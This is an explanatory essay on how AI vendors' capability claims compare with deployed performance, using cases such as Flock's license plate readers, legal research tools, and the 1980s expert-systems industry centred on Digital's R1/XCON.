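# AI vendors' capability claims and how to check them against performance in use

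## What a capability claim is and why vendors overstate

A capability claim is a seller's statement that a product can do a stated task to a stated standard. Companies that sell artificial intelligence (AI) make these claims in advertisements, tenders and sales meetings. Buyers have often found that a product did less in daily work than the claim led them to expect. Sometimes the seller had exaggerated, and sometimes the shortfall had another cause.

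Flock Safety, an American company that sells automatic license plate readers to police forces, claims that its cameras read more than 96% of license plate characters correctly in optimal conditions. The police department of Roseville, California, reviewed the 1,427 alerts that Flock sent it in 2023 and 2024, each marking a passing vehicle as stolen or used in a felony, and found that the software had misread the plate in 71% of them. Techdirt's *California Town Says Flock Cameras Misread License Plates 71% Of The Time* (2026), which relays reporting by Business Insider, also includes Flock's reply. The company said that Roseville had asked for an unusual setup that photographs only the backs of vehicles, that it had older hardware, and that its cameras were higher up and farther away than Flock recommends. Flock also said that performance had since improved, which the department disputed.

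Both figures can be true because Flock's is based on characters and Roseville's on alerts. If errors were independent, 96% accuracy per character would mean reading a seven-character plate entirely correctly only about 75% of the time (0.96⁷). Alert accuracy is even less directly related to character accuracy, because the system sends an alert only when a reading matches a list of wanted vehicles, and very few passing cars are on that list.

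### The terms

Demonstrated capability is what a system has done in a demonstration, benchmark or study. Deployed performance is how well it does in routine use, with the cases and people involved. Roseville's count measures deployed performance, while Flock's 96% describes, at best, a demonstrated capability.

Overclaiming means claiming more than the evidence supports, even if the seller sincerely believes the claim. AI washing means saying that a product uses AI, or that its AI can do something, when this is false or unsupported. Puffery is sales talk too vague to test, and the law generally does not treat it as a factual claim. The law firm Debevoise's *AI Washing* (2026) places such statements on a spectrum from defensible, such as calling basic automation "intelligent", to fraudulent, such as advertising a proprietary machine learning model while human operators do the work. Most disputes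 fall somewhere in between. *AI Washing and the Erosion of Digital Legitimacy* (2026) notes that no consistent criteria exist for the presence or degree of AI washing in a firm, so any estimate of how common it is depends heavily on who did the counting.

A claim can look precise and still leave its standard open. Around 2023, publishers of legal research software began to promise answers free of "hallucination", the tendency of language models to make up false information. Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, put more than 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters and found that each hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly asserted that a source supported a statement. LexisNexis had promised something narrower, namely that the linked citations in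 its answers were hallucination-free, as LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors* records. A hurried lawyer could easily read the narrow promise as the broad one. (LLRX also warns that these error rates are now out of date, since the tools have improved a great deal.)

### Four sources of a gap

In some cases the capability never existed. Debevoise cites a founder whom the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged with raising money by promoting an AI that was actually a group of contract workers.

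In other cases the product exists, but the test behind the claim was weak or selective. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined a face-recognition service that will check the identity of people who register for government services online. The sample in the vendor's test report was too small and did not represent the province's population. The service may still work well, but nobody could tell from the report how often it would wrongly reject people from the groups the sample had missed.

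A sound test can also mislead if the cases or users in practice differ from those tested. Flock says this happened in Roseville, where the cameras were distant and rear-facing.

A product may also work while few people use it. Ontario's public service approved one generative AI website for its staff, Microsoft Copilot Chat. Between April and August 2025, it accounted for 6% of their use of such sites, and unapproved rivals accounted for the rest. People can be reluctant to use an AI system even when they know it is good. *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market for Lemons?* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which people could make each of a series of decisions themselves or hand it to a simulated AI system. One group could identify with certainty a system that was right 90% of the time, but they handed over only 57.7% of their decisions and earned about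 a fifth less than they could have.

A vendor is plainly overclaiming only when the capability is missing or the test was weak or selective. When the cases in use differ from those in the test, the vendor has overclaimed if it had reason to expect the difference and quoted the figure without conditions. Flock did attach a condition, but a buyer can learn little from "optimal" unless the vendor specifies the camera height, distance and hardware it stands for. Low use may be due more to the buyer's training and management than to the vendor's claims.

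*The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022) drew on a repository of AI incidents to argue that many deployed products do not work, and that people debating AI policy too often assume they do. Its taxonomy, which the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) reproduces, separates engineering failures, failures after deployment, and communication failures such as overstated capabilities. The taxonomy suits the study of harm, but it has no category for a good product that goes unused. Buyers trying to explain a disappointing result also have to consider that possibility.

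### Who gains from a strong claim

A strong claim benefits a vendor immediately, while any harm to the vendor comes later, if at all. The law firm Debevoise observes that AI language can lift a company's valuation, attract customers and set the company apart when its owners want to sell it. Troutman, another law firm, says in *False Advertising Liability, FTC Scrutiny, and Competitive Litigation* (2026) that buyers value an "AI-powered" product more than a functionally identical one without the label, though it refers to surveys without naming any. A vendor that waits for a proper trial of its product also risks letting a rival announce first.

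Before buying a company, investors want the truth about its technology. Once they own it, and especially when they prepare to sell, they profit from claims that raise the price the next buyer will pay. Debevoise urges private equity firms to treat AI statements in sale documents with the same discipline as financial projections, which suggests that they do not already do so.

Paid analysts and consultants sell guidance, which sells better when a subject looks urgent, and that can favor hype or alarm. The research firm Forrester's *Rules Of The Road* retells the Roseville story without the word "characters", compares 96% accuracy directly with 71% inaccuracy, and ends by inviting clients to book a guidance session. Its argument relies on that unsound comparison, though its practical advice to test a product in the buyer's own conditions is good.

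A purchase usually has a champion inside the buying organization, the manager who proposed it. A successful launch helps that manager's career and a poor test result harms it, so the person best placed to order a test often has the least reason to want one. Purchasing rules can make this worse. When Ontario chose suppliers of AI scribes, programs that write up a doctor's notes from a recorded consultation, the accuracy of the notes counted for 4% of a bidder's score and a presence in Ontario for as much as 30%, according to Tech Newsday's *AI healthcare tools fabricate and miss critical patient information, Ontario auditors find*. Under such scoring, a vendor gains little by producing better notes. Evaluators had noticed inaccuracies in the notes of most of the approved vendors.

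The press wants striking numbers, which helps vendors when they launch a product with a round figure. The headlines of Hughes (2026), *Flock Cameras In This California Town Are Only Getting License Plates Right*, and Carscoops' *This City's AI License Plate Cameras Were Wrong 7 Out Of 10 Times* (2026) both present a share of alerts as a share of all plates. Hughes also reports that Flock's own accuracy claims have ranged from 93% to 99%.

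### When buyers cannot see quality

These incentives would matter less if buyers could check a claim before paying. In *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970), the economist George Akerlof analysed what happens when they cannot. His example was used cars, where the owner knows whether the car is a "lemon" but the buyer does not.

An invented example applies the idea to software. Ten vendors sell a program that reads invoices, and all ten claim 99% accuracy. Five are careful and spend $80,000 per customer on building, testing and upkeep to deliver a product worth $100,000 to the buyer. The other five spend $20,000 and deliver one worth $40,000. A buyer who cannot tell them apart expects $70,000 of value on average and will pay no more than that. Each careful vendor then loses at least $10,000 per sale, so it leaves the market or stops testing. Once buyers learn that only careless products remain,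 the price falls to $40,000 or less. The careful sales no longer happen, though each would have created $20,000 of value for buyer and seller to share. With these numbers, the careful vendors survive only if they make up at least two-thirds of the market.

In Akerlof's own model, car quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to change hands. But at any price *p*, only owners of cars worth less than *p* to them will sell. The average car on offer is then worth *p*/2 to its owner and three-quarters of *p* to a buyer, so buyers refuse and no car sells at any price. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money that cheated buyers lose and the honest business that dishonesty drives out.

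Erlei and colleagues tested the buyers' half of this argument on AI. Their 330 participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews over 30 rounds, with ten AI systems on offer. Three, six or nine of the systems were lemons that gave the right answer only 15% of the time. Without information about quality, participants picked lemons about as often as they would have by choosing at random, and they learned little as the rounds went by. An accuracy label helped considerably, even though a third of the lemons also carried a high score, but it helped much less when nine of the ten systems were lemons. The results support the premise that buyers struggle to judge quality from experience. They cannot show that careful AI companies leave the market, because the experiment held prices fixed and had no live sellers. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers behind the legal study, similarly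 told the reporter Steven Lerner that law firms cannot compare products and have to sort through marketing claims.

### What reputation and warranties can do

Economists have long replied to Akerlof that many sellers stay honest because cheating would lose them customers. Akerlof himself listed guarantees, brand names, chains and licensing as remedies. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (Klein and Leffler, 1981) states that repeat purchase keeps a firm honest only if the profit it would lose on future sales exceeds its one-time gain from delivering less than it promised. Good work must therefore sell for more than it costs to produce, because a firm that earns no margin on it has no future profit to lose.

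Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derived the size of that margin:

*p* = *c* + *r* (*c* − *c*₀)

Here *c* is the cost of the good product, *c*₀ the cost of the worst product a seller could pass off as it, and *r* the interest rate over the time between one purchase and the next. In the invoice example, *c* is $80,000 and *c*₀ is $20,000. If customers renew every year and interest is 10%, the lowest price that keeps a vendor honest is $86,000. The product is worth $100,000 to buyers, so careful vendors can charge enough to stay in business. With the same figures per contract but a five-year term, *r* rises to about 0.61 and the price to nearly $117,000, which no informed buyer would pay. The longest workable term in this example is about three years.

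Shapiro showed that slow detection of bad quality, customers who are slow to change their opinions, and faults that are hard to notice all have the same effect as rare purchases. Much AI software has several of these features. Hospitals and ministries buy for years at a time, and errors are scattered over thousands of cases, where nobody may be counting them. A founder who expects to sell the company before the first renewal also has little repeat business to protect. Even Klein and Leffler's result overstates how well reputation works, because they assumed that every customer hears about every cheat by the next period.

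A warranty moves risk to the seller only for what it covers. Shapiro gives the example of a washing machine that its owner expects to last ten years but that is guaranteed for only one. Klein and Leffler add that writing a guarantee and enforcing it in court cost money, even where a judge could measure performance. For AI, the parties must also agree on what counts as an error and which cases to include.

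The legal research market shows that reputation can restrain vendors' claims, but only to a degree. LLRX compared archived web pages and found that LexisNexis had changed a post's title from "Hallucination-Free" to "Trustworthy" citations, and that several smaller vendors had dropped similar promises. Harvey, an early entrant, seems never to have made such a promise, and it published its own hallucination rate. So careful sellers did survive. But vendors softened their claims mostly after outsiders had run a public test, and by then at least one lawyer had relied on the LexisNexis promise in a filing and been fined $3,500.

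### Reading accuracy figures

A buyer needs figures with fixed meanings to check a claim. In an invented example, a hospital tool scores 1,000 patients for a disease that 50 of them have, and alerts staff to everyone whose score falls in the high band.

| Score band | Alert? | Patients | True cases | Non-cases | Average predicted risk | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Yes | 135 | 40 | 95 | 60% | 30% |
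| Middle | No | 300 | 8 | 292 | 8% | 3% |
| Low | No | 565 | 2 | 563 | 1% | 0.4% |
| All | | 1,000 | 50 | 950 | 11% | 5% |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the tool flags, here 40 of 50 (80%). Specificity is the share of non-cases that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950 (90%). Positive predictive value is the share of flagged cases that are true cases, here 40 of 135 (about 30%). A vendor could truthfully advertise the same tool as "89.5% accurate" because it classifies 895 of 1,000 patients correctly, but a tool that never flagged anyone would be 95% accurate.

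Moving the alert threshold improves some figures and worsens others. If the hospital also flagged the middle band, sensitivity would rise to 96%, but specificity would fall to 59% and positive predictive value to 11%. Police forces have made a similar choice with Flock's license plate cameras. According to an explanation in Schneier on Security's *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (2026), officers want an alert even on a partial match, because part of a plate may be all they have, and they are then supposed to check the plate by eye.

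AUC measures ranking and does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random true case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table's 50 true cases and 950 non-cases form 47,500 pairs. If each tie within a band counts as half, the true case scores higher in 42,335 of them, which gives an AUC of 0.89.

Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events occur, and this tool is poorly calibrated. It predicts a 60% risk for patients in the high band, but 30% of them have the disease, and it predicts about 111 cases overall when there are 50. Halving every prediction would bring the predictions much closer to the actual rates without changing the AUC. A doctor therefore can't judge from a high AUC whether a stated risk of 60% is accurate.

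Positive predictive value also depends on how common the condition is. With the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 10 true cases in 1,000 patients, the tool would raise 8 correct alerts and 99 false ones, so its positive predictive value would be 7%. With 200 true cases, it would be 67%. A vendor that tests on a sample with a high proportion of true cases can therefore report a higher value than the tool will achieve on an ordinary ward.

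License plate readers are an extreme case because almost none of the cars they scan are wanted. Flock claims 93% accuracy per plate and takes more than 20 billion readings a month, from which the Institute for Justice (2026), a public-interest law firm, calculated that well over a billion readings a month must be wrong. Few of those will match a wanted vehicle, but even a few can outnumber the correct alerts. In a hypothetical million passing cars, 100 are wanted. If the cameras catch 80 of them and wrongly match one in every 5,000 of the others, police receive 80 correct alerts and about 200 false ones. The specificity is 99.98%, but only 29% of the alerts are right, the same share as in Roseville.

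Whether such a tool is worth having depends on the consequences of a false alert. Roseville requires officers to verify a plate themselves before stopping a car, and no wrongful stop or arrest there has come to light. Carscoops reports that the police still use the system and credit it with helping to solve crimes. The count of alerts leaves out wanted cars that the system missed, which the department has also complained about.

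## The expert-systems industry of the 1980s

Expert systems, which are programs that apply hand-written if-then rules taken from human specialists, were among the first AI products to reach the market. In the early 1980s investors and governments put large sums into companies that sold tools for building them, and forecasters expected a market worth billions of dollars by 1990. The market came to a few hundred million, and most of the vendors shrank, changed their business or sold themselves to larger firms.

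Vendors exaggerated, but the history of one system, R1, and later surveys of many others suggest that this was only part of the reason the industry collapsed.

### How an expert system is built

The knowledge base of an expert system holds the rules and facts of a narrow subject, and the inference engine applies them to the case at hand. *If It Works, It's Not AI* (Phillips, 1999), a thesis on the AI startups of the period, gives an example of a rule from MYCIN, a Stanford program of the 1970s that advised doctors on antibiotics. Under this rule, if a patient has meningitis that may be bacterial, the stained culture shows no organisms and the patient has serious burns, there is suggestive evidence of the bacterium *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*.

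Some inference engines use forward chaining, which starts from the facts and applies the rules whose conditions they meet. Others use backward chaining, which starts from a hypothesis, such as a particular infection, and looks for a rule that would support it. The engine then checks whether the facts meet that rule's conditions, and if a fact is missing, it looks for another rule from which to infer it.

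In *How the AI Boom Went Bust*, published in Communications of the ACM, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how people filled a knowledge base. A "knowledge engineer" interviewed specialists, drafted rules and ran them on test cases. When the program gave a wrong answer, the engineer traced the chain of rules behind it and asked the specialist what to change. Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor whose group built MYCIN, claimed that a few hundred well-chosen rules were enough for a program to match a skilled professional's decisions. His group also took the medical rules out of MYCIN and kept the engine, which could then run rules on any subject. Such programs, called shells, became the industry's main product.

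In *R1 And Beyond*, Stephen Polit divides expert-system work into five steps: recognizing a suitable problem, defining the task, designing the system, acquiring the knowledge and maintaining the result. He thought maintenance was probably the most expensive step, because specialists keep learning and a program that nobody updates soon goes out of date.

Knowledge engineers discover most missing rules only when a case exposes them. A program's reliability therefore depends heavily on how many different cases it has been run on, and a demonstration on a few simple ones gives little idea of how it will perform on others.

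### R1 at Digital Equipment Corporation

Digital Equipment Corporation, an American computer maker, let customers choose the components of their systems. Its VAX-11/780 computer had about 400 supported components in 1978, and a typical system used about 90. Most systems it sold were one of a kind, so staff called technical editors had to spot missing parts in each order and work out where everything went. Digital had tried several times to automate this work and failed.

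In December 1978 John McDermott and Mike Rychener of Carnegie Mellon University proposed an expert system to Digital. The responsible manager wanted to believe in it but would not fund it, so they offered to build a small prototype first. McDermott describes what followed in *The Formative Years* (1981). The prototype, R1, had about 250 rules and took three person-months to write. In April 1979 he demonstrated it to about 60 people at Digital, and it configured simple orders correctly. Nobody was convinced that it would ever cope with really complex orders, but Digital agreed to support more work.

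The company wanted to know how soon R1 would match its skilled staff. McDermott did not yet understand how complex the task was. He guessed from the mistakes R1 made on harder orders that it had about half the knowledge it needed, and he suggested four or five months. He writes that this suggestion "somehow became a commitment" to deliver a program by the end of September. The program had to configure at least 75% of orders correctly, and programmers had to be able to correct it easily when it failed. His team met the deadline with a day and a half to spare.

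The guess had been too optimistic. By September R1 had about 750 rules, roughly three times as many as the demonstration version, and the delivered version was still incomplete. Rule counts are a rough measure of knowledge, since a rewrite in 1980 cut the program to about 500 rules while adding some capabilities. But McDermott noticed that R1 needed twice as much knowledge for special situations as for the basic task, and the people at the demonstration had mostly seen the basic task.

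In October and November 1979, Digital tested R1 on the 50 most recently booked orders. Six experts checked the output, spending eight hours on the first order, two on the second and about one on each of the others. They found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Ten concerned details finer than those human configurers worked out. The experts went through the orders in groups of ten. After each group, McDermott corrected the rules, an engineer corrected the component data, and R1 ran the failed orders again along with the next ten.

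The experts were extremely impressed and thought R1 would probably do a better job than people, whose attention lapses. Digital decided to use it regularly in at least one assembly plant, and people at the company now expected it would soon configure at least 90% of orders correctly.

R1 started regular work in January 1980, with a former technical editor checking its diagrams. Digital later introduced a form for staff to fill in whenever they believed R1 had configured a system wrongly. From May to the end of the year, they filled one in for about 40% of orders. McDermott writes that this performance disturbed many people at Digital.

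### What the problem reports imply

The 40% figure overstates R1's own errors. The engineer who investigated the reports found that the problems fell fairly evenly into five classes. Three were faults in R1: wrong component descriptions in its database, wrong rules and missing rules. The fourth was errors in the data people had entered, and the fifth was reports from people who were confused when R1 had done nothing wrong. If the classes were equal, R1 was at fault in three-fifths of the reports, or about 24% of orders (0.40 × 3/5). The 12 mistakes in 50 validation orders also come to 24%.

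This comparison is an inference that McDermott does not make himself, and the close match is partly luck. He counts the mistakes in the validation but does not say how many orders contained them, so if some orders had two, fewer than 24% were wrong. Even if no order had more than one mistake, a sample of 50 is small enough that the long-run error rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%. The plant staff may also have missed fine details that six experts would catch in an hour, which would make the true error rate in use higher than the reports suggest. R1 also changed between the two counts, and by June 1980 the average order had become considerably more complex.

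R1 seems to have performed in use roughly as Digital should have expected from the validation. It configured about 76% of orders correctly, close to the 75% that McDermott's team had committed to. Staff were disappointed because they had come to expect 90%.

The 90% may have come from the repairs. By the end of the validation, the team had fixed every mistake the experts had found, so people could naturally have thought that R1 was now much better than its first score. But those 50 orders had helped to build the program, so the team could no longer use them to measure how it would do on others. A system with a true error rate of 10% would fail on 12 or more of 50 orders only about once in 300 such tests. Anyone who expected 90% was therefore assuming that a dozen repairs had more than halved R1's error rate on new orders. External validation, testing a model on data from places or times that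 played no part in building it, would have checked this assumption. Reviewing another 50 new orders would have taken the experts about 50 hours. McDermott's own explanation is that R1 had processed only a tiny fraction of the possible orders and was still "a very inexperienced configurer".

Some of R1's problems in the plants would not have shown up in any test of accuracy. About 20% of orders arrived incomplete, and R1 added the missing parts, as its builders had intended. In July 1980 a plant manager complained that this made it less helpful. When an order was incomplete, the plant assembled what it could and asked the customer about the rest, so it could not use a diagram that included parts nobody had ordered. The builders had misunderstood the job, and changing the program took them less than a person-month. R1 had also slowed down. An average order took 2.5 minutes of processor time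 at the end of the validation and about 15 minutes by August 1980, while Digital wanted it to take less than two.

McDermott valued the problem reports because they tested R1 continuously while its task was still growing. He also credited the project's spokesmen at Digital with working hard to keep anyone from counting on more than R1 could deliver. The disappointment of 1980 thus occurred even though the project's leaders were trying to restrain expectations and its builder had no product to sell at the time.

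### R1 after 1980

R1, which Digital renamed XCON, recovered and became the most famous success of the expert-systems era. Polit reports that it grew to 2,500 rules and configured every VAX-11 system that Digital made in the United States. But Digital had trouble taking it over from Carnegie Mellon. None of the engineers in the new maintenance group knew the programming language, and they needed about a year and much help from the university before they could maintain it alone. Digital then set up a training program for its other systems, with a 14-week course followed by a nine-month apprenticeship.

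Digital said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year, according to Communications of the ACM. By 1989 it had 59 technical staff maintaining its internal expert systems, compared with a planned group of 12 in 1980. Even at an assumed $150,000 each, they would have cost about $9 million a year, so XCON would have been well worth having if the claimed savings were roughly right. But the $40 million was Digital's own figure, and Digital had reasons to publicize it. It sold computers to AI developers, and in 1984 it paid $2 million for a tenth of Carnegie Group, an expert-systems company that McDermott had co-founded.

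Jerry, a reader who worked on moving R1 into Digital, gave a less flattering account in a comment on *AI memories*, a post by the software analyst Curt Monash on Software Memories. He recalls that new rules regularly sent the program into endless loops, which took hours to trace. To prevent this, the rules had to run in a fixed order, although salespeople for the method promised that the program would choose the best rule by itself. He says some of the hardest work was done in ordinary program code instead of rules. McDermott confirms that the first version used such code for two subtasks, because the experts had sworn, wrongly, that they had explained everything about those subtasks. Jerry still considered XCON quite useful.

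Other companies were much less likely to get the same result by buying a tool. Digital had a costly, frequent and well-defined problem, a university team to write the first version, and the money to keep dozens of people working on the rules.

### The companies and their tools

Four companies led the market for shells, and the press called them the "Gang of Four". The table combines Phillips's figures with prices from INPUT's *Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems* (1985), a market research report for computer managers, and the later histories from Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*.

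| Company | Founded | Funding by 1986 | Main tool | Price in 1985 | Later history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1979 | $15 million | ART | $48,000–60,000 | Another company bought it in 1999 |
| IntelliCorp | 1980 | $29 million | KEE | $60,000 | Sold its assets in 2019 |
| Teknowledge | 1981 | $17 million | S.1 | $50,000–80,000 | Closed between 2007 and 2010 |
| Carnegie Group | 1983 | $11 million | Knowledge Craft | Not listed | Logica bought it in 1998 |

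Many of these tools ran on workstations built for Lisp, the programming language that most AI researchers used. Symbolics, the best-known maker, charged between $59,000 and $84,000 for its 3600 model. Running KEE on one would therefore have cost a company at least $119,000 for the machine and software, before any work on writing rules.

For that money, a customer got an engine with no knowledge in it. The vendors thought they could sell shells as ordinary products, with a little training, and leave the rest to the customer's own computer department. Phillips found that most departments could not do this without a great deal of consulting. They rarely had Lisp programmers, and they had to build their own connections between the shell and the company's databases. IntelliCorp ran apprenticeships to teach customers how to build systems, but its own engineers built, or closely helped to build,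 most of the successful KEE applications. KEE clearly worked as intended when its makers used it, but the vendors overestimated how many customers could do the same.

Sales demonstrations did little to correct this. Teknowledge's standard demonstration was a "Wine Advisor" of about 40 rules that chose a wine to go with a meal. When Monash suggested a more serious demonstration, the company replied that it lacked the resources. He writes that this reply made him alarmed at how hard the technology was to use, and that he should have paid more attention to his alarm.

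The high prices did not last. Former executives and researchers discussed what had happened to the industry at a 2018 meeting in California, transcribed in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018). Feigenbaum, who had co-founded both Teknowledge and IntelliCorp, said the early companies suffered from "great hubris" about how hard their software was to copy. Teknowledge was charging thousands of dollars for a tool when a $99 PC program appeared that he said did the same thing. A newer company, Neuron Data, sold a graphical tool for about $2,500. DuPont gave its chemists cheap tools and taught them to write their own rules, which Feigenbaum said worked well.

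### Forecasts and the people who made them

In 1986, published forecasts for the 1990 AI market ranged from $2 billion, in *Financial World*, to $12 billion, from the consulting firm Arthur D. Little. Phillips puts actual revenue at about $400 million, which makes the forecasts five to 30 times too high. She warns that even reputable magazines gave very different figures for the same year. Some market researchers expected sales of Lisp machines alone to reach $1 billion by 1990. INPUT, another market research firm, mentioned that number sarcastically and accused the press and its competitors of "stirring up the pot".

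People who encouraged others to invest often stood to gain. Feigenbaum campaigned for a large national program by warning that Japan would otherwise overtake the United States in computing, and in 1983 he published a book about the threat with Pamela McCorduck. He may well have believed the warning, but he was also a founder of companies that would benefit. Arthur D. Little had its own business in the field and by 1990 was one of the leading consultants on expert systems. Monash covered the AI companies as an analyst. In Software Memories' *Historical notes on artificial intelligence* (2015), he regrets earning investment banking fees by encouraging people to put money into Teknowledge (the company with the wine demonstration), Symbolics and Artificial Intelligence Corporation. All three investments lost money. His work for Teknowledge earned him the largest banking bonus of his career.

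Independent observers had trouble getting reliable numbers. The newsletter editor Paul Harmon estimated the size of the American market each year by asking vendors about their sales. In Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now* (1990), he complained that many vendors who used to cooperate had become very reluctant. He estimated that tool vendors had earned $104.7 million in 1989, including consulting. This figure was rough, as his text and his table differed by $6.5 million for one group of products, and a rival research firm's totals were about twice as high.

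Harmon's own forecasts had also been too optimistic. He had expected vendors to sell 7,000 medium-sized tools in 1989, and they sold about 4,500. He had expected them to sell 400 mainframe tools, and they sold about 237. He still announced in January 1990 that "the AI winter is over" and that the surviving vendors were about to enjoy some prosperous years. At the 2018 meeting he said that the market had never existed and that the business model had been wrong from the beginning.

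### The 1984 warning and the collapse

Some researchers had expected trouble. At the 1984 conference of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence, when investment was growing quickly and the event was starting to resemble a trade show, a panel discussed "The Dark Ages of AI". Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who built R1) spoke of "deep unease" that excessive expectations would end in disaster. In his worst case for the next five years, the Strategic Computing Initiative, a large American military program, would fail because its autonomous vehicles did not work. Japan would give up on its own program, every startup would fail, big companies would lose interest, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects to avoid mentioning AI. He said some people called this scenario the "AI Winter".

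INPUT reported other doubts from the same period. Lewis Branscomb, IBM's chief scientist, warned that excessive claims had given the public unreasonable expectations in other fields. One conference attendee said speakers had described very few applications, successful or not. The attendee thought it more likely that there was not yet much to report than that companies were keeping their successes secret, as some people supposed.

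Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the disaster happened the way Drew McDermott had described. The military research agency DARPA abandoned its autonomous land vehicle at the end of 1987. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun overtook Lisp machines and cost far less. Several tool vendors went out of business in 1987 and 1988. Senator recalls that research funding dried up and that applicants avoided the term AI, sometimes inventing synonyms such as "automated cognition".

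The worst case did not fully come true, though. IntelliCorp made almost $1 million in profit on revenue of $22 million in 1989, although it never had another profitable year. Carnegie Group had yet to make a profit in 1989, but it was later profitable for eight quarters and sold shares to the public in 1995. Cutter Information Corp. said that customers had grown steadily more confident while their suppliers struggled, and that several hundred medium or large systems and several thousand smaller ones were in use. Phillips, by contrast, concluded that companies had put very few of their expert systems into use. The two may have been counting different things, since Harmon would count a small troubleshooting program on a personal computer, but someone studying the makers of $60,000 tools hardly would.

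### How far overclaiming explains the collapse

Overclaiming explains the forecasts and the money that followed them better than it explains what happened to the systems companies built. In *Early Expert Systems* (1995), Gill used the telephone to trace many of the commercial applications listed in a 1987 catalog. By 1992 about a third were still thriving, while most of the others had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. He found that most of these short lives were not due to a failure to meet technical or economic goals but mainly to managerial problems: users did not accept the system, its developers left, the company struggled to move from development to maintenance, or its priorities changed.

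One of IntelliCorp's projects had already ended in this way. The company was helping to build SeatAdvisor, a program meant to get the airline Northwest Orient the highest possible price for each seat. Northwest merged with Republic Airlines during the work, and Northwest's managers stopped the project because they found it too distracting. Nothing in this account suggests that the program worked badly or that anyone had exaggerated what it could do.

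Gill's findings do not fully clear the vendors. His sample came from a catalog of commercial applications, so it probably missed many projects that failed before anyone could list them. Users may also reject a system because it is often wrong or does not fit their work, as the plant manager's complaint about R1 shows, and a survey could record this as a problem of acceptance. Vendors also shared responsibility for maintenance problems if they sold a shell as a way to replace scarce specialists without saying that the buyer would need other scarce specialists to maintain it. They had then left out what was probably the largest cost, which both Polit and INPUT had warned about in print by 1985. It is also hard to judge whether one-third surviving is a poor result without knowing how long ordinary business software lasted at the time.

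Other surveys also found that the expert systems in real use were modest. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 systems in use, many of which had cut tasks from days to hours or minutes. Companies like to publish their successes, so this count is little help in estimating the failure rate. In a British study for a government research program, d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins found that working systems were relatively simple and that executives widely misunderstood what expert systems were. Another British survey, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found that companies made very little use of them, and often only for routine work.

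A few systems seem to have done extremely well. Neuron Data's tool became part of a program that the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network used to detect money laundering. Alain Rappaport, a founder of Neuron Data, told the 2018 meeting that the program's rules were incredibly simple and that its users had spoken of a return of over $1 billion. In 1984 a man from United Airlines told a small conference that the airline's in-house pricing system was earning over $100 million a year. Monash, who was there, assumed the man had misspoken, but others took him seriously. Both figures are secondhand recollections, so they show at most that some users were very satisfied.

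Haigh compares expert systems with relational databases, which became a commercial product at about the same time. Both began as bold ideas, and experts disagreed about whether they were practical. Universities and industrial laboratories built impressive prototypes of both, and startups with close ties to universities sold both as general-purpose software. INPUT listed databases among the technologies that people had first overrated and then undervalued. Yet the database companies thrived, and Oracle became one of the most successful businesses in the world. Two cases are too few to establish why the expert-systems industry collapsed, and nobody has measured whether database vendors exaggerated as much. But it is hard to blame the collapse on hype, academic founders or venture capital alone, since database companies had these too.

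Expert-system shells demanded more skill of the customer than database software did. Haigh argues that most companies could not build up the skills to use expert-system software effectively. At the 2018 meeting, he told the founders that they had written software "designed by geniuses to be used by geniuses". A database customer already had records to store, but the buyer of a shell first had to get knowledge out of people's heads, and do it again for each new subject. Feigenbaum told the group that a friend, the head of Fujitsu's laboratories, had summed up his company's experience as "it's too hard to get the knowledge".

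The founders never agreed on why the industry declined. In the session on the decline, also in the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), Feigenbaum said that the companies had been unable to attract first-rate managers. Doug Lenat, who had advised Inference, said that its tool was so complicated that customers began by turning off its best features. Harmon said that there had been too little demand, and others at the table immediately disagreed. Brad Allen of Inference blamed early government money. He said that his company was earning a million dollars a month almost as soon as it started shipping, but the buyers were early adopters who wanted to learn about the technology, and many later decided that it was too expensive or that they could do the work themselves. The speakers were explaining their own failures from memory, more than 20 years later. Still, Allen's account helps to show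 why sensible people believed the forecasts, because early sales looked like strong evidence of lasting demand.

### Calls for better evaluation, then and now

Buyers in the 1980s could have found good advice on testing. In 1985, INPUT told managers to concentrate on quality and cost, start with a noncritical application, and treat general claims about productivity with great skepticism. It warned that expert systems would be expensive and that "they may not work, and you may not know it". Programs tended to fail near the limits of their subject without any sign that they had reached them. Brian McCune, a founder of another AI company, told the 2018 meeting that clients wanted to recoup their money within a year, and that he doubted the industry had ever got as far as calculating for them whether they would.

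A business magazine had listed a transportation company as a user of expert systems, so INPUT also telephoned the vice president in charge of the company's computers to check. He did not know what made an expert system different. He explained that the program was a dispatching system that used linear programming, a standard mathematical method. He said it outperformed some of the less experienced dispatchers but not the veterans, and was most useful for training. This is much more informative than a claim of "expert performance" because it specifies which dispatchers the program could match.

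In 1981 John McDermott worried that even R1's supporters did not realize it would always make mistakes. They thought of it as a program, which is supposed to be free of errors once finished, but he thought of it as an expert, who never finishes learning. He doubted whether a large corporation would be emotionally ready to give real responsibility to a program it knew to be fallible. Polit advised companies to work out in advance how much they would commit and what they expected in return.

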